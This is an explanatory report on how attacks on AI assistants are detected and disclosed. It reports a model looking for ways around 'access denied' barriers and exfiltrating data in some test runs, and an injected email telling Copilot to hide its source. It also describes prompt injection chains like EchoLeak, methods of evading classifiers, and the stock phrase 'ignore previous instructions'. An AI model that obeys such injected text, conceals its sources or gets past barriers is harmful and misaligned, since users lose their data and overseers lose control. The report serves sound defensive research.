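EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example of where a defender might have noticed an attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from Aim Labs' account. An outsider sent a user one email. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, private data left the company without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had defences at several points in the attack's path.

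| Stage | What could have caught it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Filters for spam and malware | The email was plain text, with no attachment to catch |
| Microsoft's software scans it for injected instructions | A classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into categories | The instructions read like a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them |
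| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files to answer the user | A record of what Copilot read | Copilot read only what the user was allowed to read |
| Copilot writes an answer with private data inside a web address | A filter that removes outside links | The link was in a format that the filter didn't recognise |
| The user's program loads an image from that address | A rule that allows images only from approved domains | The request went through an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on |

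The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The user would have seen something like a broken image, with no hint that a stranger's email was involved.

The records in this chain look alarming only in combination, because one answer drew on an outsider's email and on confidential files and then caused a request to the internet. To see that, a company needs a record that links each answer to everything the assistant read and every request that followed. Separate logs for mail, files and web traffic contain the evidence, but an analyst would have to know which entries to compare.

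Sometimes the company's own records contain no evidence of the attack. *ShadowLeak* was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the provider's own servers, so it might appear neither in the user's browser history nor in the monitoring software on the company's computers. Only the provider could have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August.

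The false security warning that Figueroa reported in Gemini would leave even less evidence. The victim reads the summary and makes a phone call, so no data crosses the network. Unless the provider keeps the text of summaries, nobody can search for the attack afterwards.

Developers can look for these blind spots before an attacker does. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool, built mostly at Google, for finding where injected instructions get into an agent. The tool lists the agent's tools and outside sources, then writes realistic requests that make the agent read each source and quote or summarise what it finds. A second model checks the complete record of the run, including the retrieved text, the written reasoning and the tool calls, for a change of purpose or an unusual action. When the tool finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that route and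 searches for others. It found hidden injections even in agents protected by Spotlighting, MELON and PIGuard. The same kind of record would also help after a real attack, when somebody has to work out which of 200 emails misled the assistant.

### Detectors for inputs, outputs and actions

Ordinary logs don't record what a sentence means, so defenders add detectors that analyze meaning. A detector can be placed at any of three points, and each placement has a weakness that another can partly cover.

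An input detector checks the email before it reaches the assistant. It can stop an attack before anything happens, but it has to predict what the text would make the model do. An output detector checks the summary before it reaches the user. It can catch a link that the user never asked for, but a false statement in a summary can look just like a true one. An action detector monitors what the assistant tries to do with its tools. It can flag an outgoing message when the user asked for a summary, without having to interpret the email, but it can't detect an attack that involves no action.

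Google layers its defences for Gmail and Docs in a similar way. Fixed rules cover things like web addresses, which tools the assistant may use in succession, and when the user must confirm. Trained classifiers and prompted language models screen for attacks that no rule describes. The rules are cruder but faster to change. When a new attack appears, engineers can block its distinctive text through a configuration update while they retrain the classifiers on variants of it. Google measures what each layer contributes by running simulated attacks with the layer on and with it off.

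Layers of defense help only if they fail on different attacks. EchoLeak got through several layers because its designers had a different way past each one. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a detector usually evade it. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

A filter that is too weak to be the only barrier between a stranger and private data can still be useful as an alarm. An attacker who needs 100 attempts to get past it sets off about 99 alerts, so the defender can suspend the account or study the attempts long before one succeeds. An email scammer can partly avoid detection by sending each victim a single message. Individual customers can't see that others received the same message, but a provider that scans mail for millions of users can spot the same odd paragraph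 arriving in thousands of inboxes.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented detectors guard against jailbreaks rather than prompt injections in emails. Anthropic uses them with its Claude models to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has published figures on their effectiveness and drawbacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first design. It starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers. Software then translates the examples, rewords them and turns them into jailbreak attempts, and the researchers train two classifiers on the results.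 One checks the user's prompt. The other rescores Claude's answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which meant getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report at first seemed to show a successful attack, but the surrounding software was at fault because it kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

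The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more practical version and tested it automatically, without repeating the 3,000 hours. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug-bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

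#### What the first design missed

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that exploited the use of separate classifiers to check the prompt and the answer. Attackers could scatter harmless-looking fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and have Claude reassemble them, so the prompt classifier did not detect the question. They could also have Claude use agreed substitutes for dangerous terms, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The answer then looked harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

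*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, so a detector that needs less compute now runs first, and the exchange classifier reads only what that detector finds suspicious.

In the final version the cheap detector is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

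p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe's scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

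When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system sends it to the larger classifier and combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage of the redesign with human attackers. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

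| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Production requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% on one of its larger models, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

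The other improvements are less certain than they look. Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published in 2025. But when the researchers retested the old design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw. If the system were no stronger than the 2025 design, the same effort would have found an average of between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result favours the new system but is weak evidence of how large the gain is. No attacker in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it. Experts outside the programme had found some for the version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI's automated method appeared a month after the paper.

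#### Choosing which mistakes to make

A classifier gives a score, and its operators choose the threshold at which it acts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", blocking many probably harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

For biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject, so a student's question about cells would be answered by a less capable model. The diversions also affected benchmark results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, dropping it from second place to 94th.

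In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. That cut the diversions by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful requests, but it doesn't report how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

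Anthropic claims that a new version of its hacking classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure comes from a fixed test, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new techniques.

### Why most alarms are false

If attacks are rare enough, even an accurate detector can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose an email provider scans a million messages, 10 of which contain hostile instructions. If its detector catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will flag 9 hostile messages and about 5,000 harmless ones.

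- Real attacks caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless emails flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 5,009 ≈ 0.18%

An analyst would open more than 500 alarms, on average, for each real attack. Reviewing all of the roughly 5,000 alarms at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, and the analyst would come to expect false alarms long before finishing.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every attack, only 10 of its 5,010 alarms would be real. The false positive rate matters far more, because it applies to nearly a million emails. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only nine harmless emails in a million, a rate of about 0.0009%.

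Few detectors are that precise, so defenders combine them. Suppose a second, slower detector runs only on the flagged emails, where it detects 90% of the real attacks and misclassifies 1% of the harmless emails as attacks. That leaves 58 alarms, about eight of them real attacks, and an analyst can check all 58 in an afternoon.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, but both may wrongly flag the same harmless email, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning. The table includes a case in which the second detector wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless emails that the first one flagged.

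The table also includes a narrower trigger, which raises an alarm only if the assistant reads a flagged email and then tries to send something outside the company. That row is based on the assumption that six of the nine detected attacks would set off this alarm, along with one in a thousand of the harmless flagged emails.

| Set-up | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
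|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Second detector with unrelated mistakes | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Second detector with similar mistakes | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Alarm only if the assistant tries to send something | 6 | 5 | 55% |

The narrow trigger gives the best alarms but misses the most attacks, including every false warning with a phone number. A provider could use it to decide when to alert an analyst at night and use a simpler response for the rest, such as removing all links from the summary of any flagged email. That response doesn't require certainty that an email is hostile, and a wrong guess inconveniences the user very little.

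The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's two-stage system. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 passed on and 500 refused. The system would be unusable if it refused every exchange the probe flagged.

Detectors can also run after the conversation, when a false alarm doesn't interrupt anybody. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess whether the conversation is safe. Claude returns the kind of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged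 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

At that rate a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags, so the priority score is essential. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't reflect conversations that both classifiers missed. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The method would work less well for the email assistant, because the provider would be relying on the judgement of a model that the email had just misled.

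### Attacks spread over a session

These calculations all treat each email or exchange as a separate case. An attacker can therefore evade detection by splitting the attack into parts that each look ordinary.

An assistant that can send messages might read an email saying that the user's accountant has a new address, and update the address book. Later the user asks it to send the accountant last year's tax return, and it does. The email resembles thousands of genuine ones, and the user did ask for the return to be sent. Detecting the attack requires knowing that the address came from a stranger's email.

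Microsoft reported in its June 2026 review that its red team had found gradual manipulation of this kind highly effective, and that most of the systems the team attacked could not analyse behaviour over a whole session.

A whole session is more informative than a single step. Suppose one session in 100,000 is an attack, and a certain slightly odd step is twice as common in attacks as in normal use. One such step raises the odds to only 2 in 100,000, which is too low to justify a review. If ten steps like this occur in one session, and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 1 in 100. An alert would still probably be a false alarm, but the session is a good candidate for a second check.

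Microsoft recommends tracking where an agent's accumulated context came from, watching for unusual build-up, and limiting how much outside material can influence one session. It also suggests monitoring how often an agent asks for approval, since a burst of requests may mean somebody is trying to wear the user down. These measures require the operator to keep long records of what people's assistants read and did. For an email assistant, those records contain private correspondence, which makes them a target for theft.

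### Comparing the red team's log with the blue team's

During ordinary work, the blue team can't easily measure what it misses, because missed attacks don't appear in its records. A red-team exercise solves this problem because the red team knows exactly what it did and when.

At Google, the red and blue teams compare records after an exercise, using the red team's activity log. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the log also provides an audit trail that protects both the live systems and the testers, and it lets the blue team tell the exercise apart from a real attack happening at the same time.

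For the email assistant, an invented comparison might look like this:

| Time | Red team's log | Blue team's records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sends the email to a test account | Normal delivery, no alert |
| 09:40 | Asks for a summary, and the malicious link appears | Nothing, because the company doesn't store summaries |
| 09:41 | Clicks the link, and fake private data leaves | Request to an unknown domain, alert at 09:55 |
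| 10:30 | Exercise continues | An analyst opens the alert |

Each gap needs a different fix. At 09:00 the company had a record but no rule to turn it into an alert. At 09:40 it had no record, so no rule could have helped. At 09:41 the detection worked, but the analyst saw the alert 49 minutes after the data had gone.

Delays like the last one are becoming more serious as attackers use AI. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, writes that an AI agent with a foothold in a network often reaches its goal before a human analyst can review the alert. Agents read system documentation and find carelessly stored passwords much faster than a person could. If an attack takes four minutes and the analyst arrives after half an hour, even a perfect detector records the loss without preventing it.

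Faster detection therefore has to come with automatic responses, which make false alarms more disruptive. A company can tolerate 5,000 false alarms in a queue, but not if each one suspends an employee's account. The best responses to automate are those that are easy to undo, such as holding an outgoing message for ten minutes.

Fabian adds that employees now use AI agents that read documentation and open many files at machine speed, just as an attacker's agent does, so the blue team has to tell the two apart. He suggests that red teams build their own attacking agent, one part at a time, and use it to test whether the defenders can keep up. He concedes that there is little hard intelligence yet about the agents real attackers are building.

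### Injections found in the wild

Researchers have started to search for injections that people have already planted. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. Most of the rest were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The confirmed cases amount to about one per 100,000 addresses, which happens to be the rate in the email example.

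The most common template among these injections told an AI system to return random numbers, and other site owners wanted to keep AI crawlers from using their content or to get a favourable mention, so many were not attacks in the usual sense. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page's code that a browser never displays. The researchers then tested a selection of the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and compliance fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

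Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. Searching only for suspicious phrases produced mostly false positives, so Google filtered first by phrase, then had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place, and finally used human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a small number of malicious injections meant to steal data or delete files. The malicious injections were crude, but they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real injections in the same week.

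Both searches looked for well-known phrases, so they would tend to find crude injections. The EchoLeak email was worded as an ordinary business request and might have matched none of those phrases. The searches also covered public web pages rather than email, which a scammer would use to mislead an email assistant. The results are good evidence that people are experimenting with injections, but they do little to rule out more sophisticated attacks.

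### Why prompt injection is missing from the incident counts

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. However, Coker reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

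OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true of Google and Microsoft, but it is harder to believe of everyone else, given that Cobalt's customers had resolved only 38% of their serious AI findings.

Another possibility is that criminals seldom bother. The crude injections found on the web fit this explanation, as does the success of ordinary phishing, which works whether or not the target has an AI assistant. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025, which it takes as a sign that attackers haven't yet adopted them on a large scale. It expects that to change as agents become more capable and attacks become cheaper.

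Poor detection would produce the same low count. After EchoLeak, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Anthropic reviewed recent usage after the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak and, as Kovacs reported, found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards. Both companies could search far more data than an outsider, but a search finds only what the logs contain and the detectors recognise. Most companies that run an AI assistant have much less data to search.

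Some of the missing incidents may be on the list under another category. The public records of EchoLeak, for example, describe it as an information-disclosure flaw, and sensitive information disclosure is OWASP's second-ranked risk. A database that classifies incidents by their result will undercount an attack method that can lead to many results.

The incident count alone can't show which explanation is right, but a red team can test the one about poor detection. If it sends 20 realistic injections and the blue team notices two, the company is detecting about a tenth of such attacks, and three recorded incidents might mean that thirty took place. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and real scammers may write cruder emails than the red team does. If the blue team notices 18 of the 20, a low incident count is much better evidence that few attacks took place.

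## Reporting findings and fixes to others

A fixed finding is still useful to people outside the team that fixed it. Other companies may have built assistants on the same model, and customers have to decide whether the product is safe to keep using. They don't all need the same report:

| Reader | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Product team | The exact email, the settings and the logs, so that engineers can reproduce the attack |
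| Model supplier | The model release, the text around the email, and how often the model obeyed it without the product's other safeguards |
| Other companies using the model | Whether their products are likely to have the same weakness, and what to switch off in the meantime |
| Customers | Which version contains the fix, in a statement from the vendor |
| Regulators | Whether anyone came to harm, how many people, and when |
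| The public | What the assistant can't protect them from |

Companies often neglect to report findings and fixes to their customers. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer of the AI code editor Cursor complained in 2026 that press coverage was the only available source of information about a security fix. Most companies' security reviews won't accept press coverage in place of a statement from the vendor.

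### A report on the email assistant

A complete report can fit on one page. The figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A hidden instruction in an email puts a malicious link in the summary |
| Conditions | Complete product on test accounts, with the exact model release, standing instructions and settings recorded |
| Attacker | An outsider who knows the user's address |
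| Original result | The link appeared in 84 of 300 attempts (28%) |
| Severity | Important under Microsoft's rules, because the user has to click |
| Detection | No alert, because the company didn't store summaries |
| Fix | Software now removes every web address from summaries |
| Replay after the fix | 0 of 300 attempts |
| Adaptive retest | 50 scenarios, up to 200 attempts in each, by an attacking model that knew about the fix and saw every summary |
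| Malicious link | Appeared in no scenario |
| False warning with a phone number | Appeared in 0 scenarios after 1 attempt, 3 after 10, 11 after 100 and 13 after 200 |
| Ordinary use | 194 of 200 summaries acceptable before the fix, 191 after |
| Remaining risk | False warnings still get through; the head of the product accepted this until March, when the team will review it |
| Next retest | At any change of model, tools or instructions |

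If the developers published only the replay results, readers would conclude the problem was gone. The adaptive retest shows a persistent scammer could still get a false warning into about a quarter of the scenarios. The entry on remaining risk names the person who accepted it and sets a date, so the finding can't stay open just because everyone has forgotten it.

The product team and the model supplier need the successful emails themselves. The public version can leave them out and keep everything else.

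### What the laboratories publish

In January 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University complained in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that AI red-teaming exercises varied widely in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, and what the organisation then disclosed or fixed.

Developers now publish many of their red-teaming results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Google calls its versions model cards. The cards have no common format, but some contain much of what the one-page report would.

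OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is one of the more detailed cards. On the company's own test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. In Gray Swan's outside test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a customer who saw only "99.79%" would think the model much safer than one who saw both results.

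OpenAI also clearly states the conditions of its jailbreak tests. It ran them on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. For the tests with fixed prompts, it gives 95% confidence intervals, and half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. For the tests with longer conversations, it reports results by number of attempts and counts Astra as successful only if it resists every attempt.

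OpenAI warns that the older models' scores in its before-and-after comparisons may come from later versions of those models, so they may not match the scores it published at launch. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Dropping them is sensible, but it makes progress over several years harder to follow.

OpenAI also reports failures that remain. In one test, Astra was supposed to stop when it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, but it looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, Astra still had a data-exfiltration rate of 4.5% under its default rules about when to ask the user. These failures can happen without an outside attacker, but a company that connects the model to its email should know about them.

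The card also has a dated change log. Within three weeks of publication, OpenAI had corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and added a warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

A card's figures apply only to the models it names. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. If the test was the same one used for Astra, Sol failed about fourteen times as often as Astra. A developer who saw Astra's figure attributed only to "GPT-6" and then chose Sol would be relying on the wrong number.

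Newer models can be less resistant to jailbreaks than older ones. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary, in which OpenAI says it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI's safety work, credits the company with reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

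Anthropic also publishes attempt limits. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave success rates after one attempt and after 200, with and without added safeguards, which is close to the ideal format. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that the June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections against the model in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

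Digital Applied's summary leaves open whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios, and the difference is enormous. If it is a share of scenarios, almost none of them fell even after 200 attempts. If it is a share of attempts, and each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model refuses malicious hacking requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but that it refuses more of the legitimate ones too.

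Google's model cards have been harder to use for this purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) takes its content-safety results from automated tests rather than red teaming, and reports them as changes from another model's score. An improvement of five percentage points could mean failures fell from 6% to 1% or from 50% to 45%. Readers also have to look up the evaluation method in an earlier model's card.

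Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is more substantial, with sections on safeguards, monitoring after launch and independent outside testing. But Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published how the success rate of injections against Argon changes with more attempts in a research paper, which a customer comparing suppliers has to know exists.

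Disclosures have also come late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that the card still hadn't appeared a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists the card as "updated" on 27 June 2025, but doesn't show when customers first had it.

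### External red teaming before release

Readers of a company's own card depend on the company's choice of tests. One remedy is to let outsiders attack the model before its release. OpenAI has done this since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outside experts bring knowledge the company lacks and reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

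OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompts and the model's responses, the type of problem, a risk level, and the reasons for that level. Staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. In tests of GPT-4o, for example, the model sometimes began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and an automated test for whether the model departs from the approved voices.

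Ahmad and colleagues' list of common elements in a tester's record omits the number of attempts, which an engineer needs to tell a rare failure from a constant one. On publication, they say only that a developer "might" disclose which versions testers attacked and when, who the testers were, and selected examples that influenced its decisions. OpenAI has published such details in several system cards, but under this approach the company decides what to include. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teaming needs outside thresholds and a way to hold developers accountable for the findings.

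Testers can find different things depending on which version they receive. They can learn what the model can do from an early version without safeguards, but the results may be obsolete by release. A finished product shows what users will face, but its outer defences can hide a weakness in the model.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why access matters. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received several versions of the model on 26 October. One had the surrounding biological classifiers switched off, and it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new one refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

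Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests, so testers who saw only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio's account gives the finding, the fix, the retest and the dates, which is more than most public reports do. However, the retest used the same benchmark that had exposed the weakness. The model refused every request on it, which shows that OpenAI fixed that failure but is weaker evidence that the model would refuse requests in a different form.

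### How uninvited researchers report flaws

Most people who find a flaw have no agreement with the developer. The usual practice in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common deadline. A deadline gives the developer both time and a reason to prepare a fix.

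The flaw may then receive a CVE number. Its record normally names a product and the affected versions, and customers compare those with the software they run. EchoLeak fitted this system well enough because it affected one product, which Microsoft could repair.

Many weaknesses in models fit badly into reporting systems designed for ordinary software flaws. A jailbreak may work intermittently on several companies' models and continue to work on some of them after an update. The supplier of a hosted model may change it without giving customers a new version number. It is also unclear whether a reworded jailbreak counts as a new flaw or the old one.

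Databases made for AI record such weaknesses differently from CVE records, which have no natural place for how often a model failed a test. An entry from the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), covers OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, as hosted by Together AI. A scanning program called Garak sent the model long prompts designed to hijack it, and the model failed 3 of 256 checks.

The AVID entry could still mislead a customer. He et al. used attacks that adapted to the model and hijacked gpt-oss-20b on 37 of 40 tasks. Their tasks were different and chosen to be vulnerable, but the contrast with the AVID entry shows why a database entry should state whether the attack was fixed or adaptive.

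#### Bounties and legal protection

Bug bounties give researchers a reason to report flaws privately, but they often exclude failures specific to AI. OpenAI's original 2023 programme excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers. Google's programme for its AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that leak data or make an assistant take unauthorised actions, but it also excludes jailbreaks. A company can fix a leaking server once and pay once, but it could receive endless rewordings of the same jailbreak. Some companies therefore run separate contests with a stricter target, such as Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak.

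A flaw outside the bounty's scope can still hurt customers. If the company handles reports only through its bounty program, the researcher may get a form letter, and the report may never reach the engineers.

Researchers also take a legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a product's terms of service may forbid the attacks a researcher needs to try. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not treat testing a chatbot for bias as security research, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to researchers who follow its published rules.

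### The Cursor dispute

An attempt at coordinated disclosure failed in July 2026, when Mindgard, which sells AI red teaming and other security services, publicly disclosed a flaw in the code editor Cursor that the editor's maker had not visibly fixed.

Cursor relies on Git, the change-tracking program. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* explains that, on Windows, the editor looked for Git in several places, including the folder of the project the developer had just opened. An attacker could put a malicious program named git.exe in that folder, and Cursor would run it without asking. Mindgard demonstrated this by renaming the Windows calculator, and calculator windows kept appearing while the project stayed open. The attack didn't involve the model, so it required no prompt injection.

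Mindgard says it reported the flaw on 15 December 2025, the day it found it, and got no confirmation. After Mindgard asked publicly for a contact, Cursor's head of security blamed a failure in an automated process and invited the company to a private bounty programme on the platform HackerOne. HackerOne first closed the report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard says its later requests for updates went unanswered. It published its findings on 14 July 2026, 211 days after the first report, with advice on blocking the malicious program or opening unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine.

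Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defended the decision on scope and apologised for the silence. Cursor argued that customers share responsibility for security because they choose which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor. It also said the practical risk was limited because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the project already contained the malicious file. Customers who handle untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens those projects in a restricted mode.

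Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that this setting was off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Developers routinely open strangers' code to inspect it without expecting it to run. Mindgard also pointed out that several other Git tools had fixed the same kind of flaw, and that a bounty's scope determines who gets paid and has no bearing on whether customers deserve a fix.

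Outside records support Mindgard's view that the flaw is severe. Three days after publication, the flaw had a CVE number and a high severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). Software from the security company VulnCheck generated the record. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as an untrusted search path, a well-known type. The score assumes that the victim has to open the project, so Mindgard's description "zero-click" is a slight exaggeration.

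The date of the fix is less clear. The customer who asked for an advisory cited press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the company had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. In August, Cursor updated its statement to tell users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The editor now finds Git by a checked, absolute path and rejects any copy inside the open folder.

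Mindgard profits from attention to AI security, and its post is careless in places, giving the number of new Cursor versions since the report as more than 197 in one passage and more than 70 in another. But Cursor did not dispute that the program would run, and it later made the change Mindgard had asked for. Cursor was entitled to refuse a reward, but its argument about shared responsibility is weaker because customers can't take responsibility for a decision the software never shows them.

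Cursor had handled another report better. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes a flaw that the security company Novee reported privately. Cursor finished the fix in February 2026, and Novee published the details on 28 April, which gave customers about two months to update.

### When to publish

People who favour publication argue that users can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about. They add that criminals may already have found it, and that a maker that ignores private reports may respond to public ones. Opponents reply that publication informs every attacker at once, including those who couldn't have found the flaw themselves.

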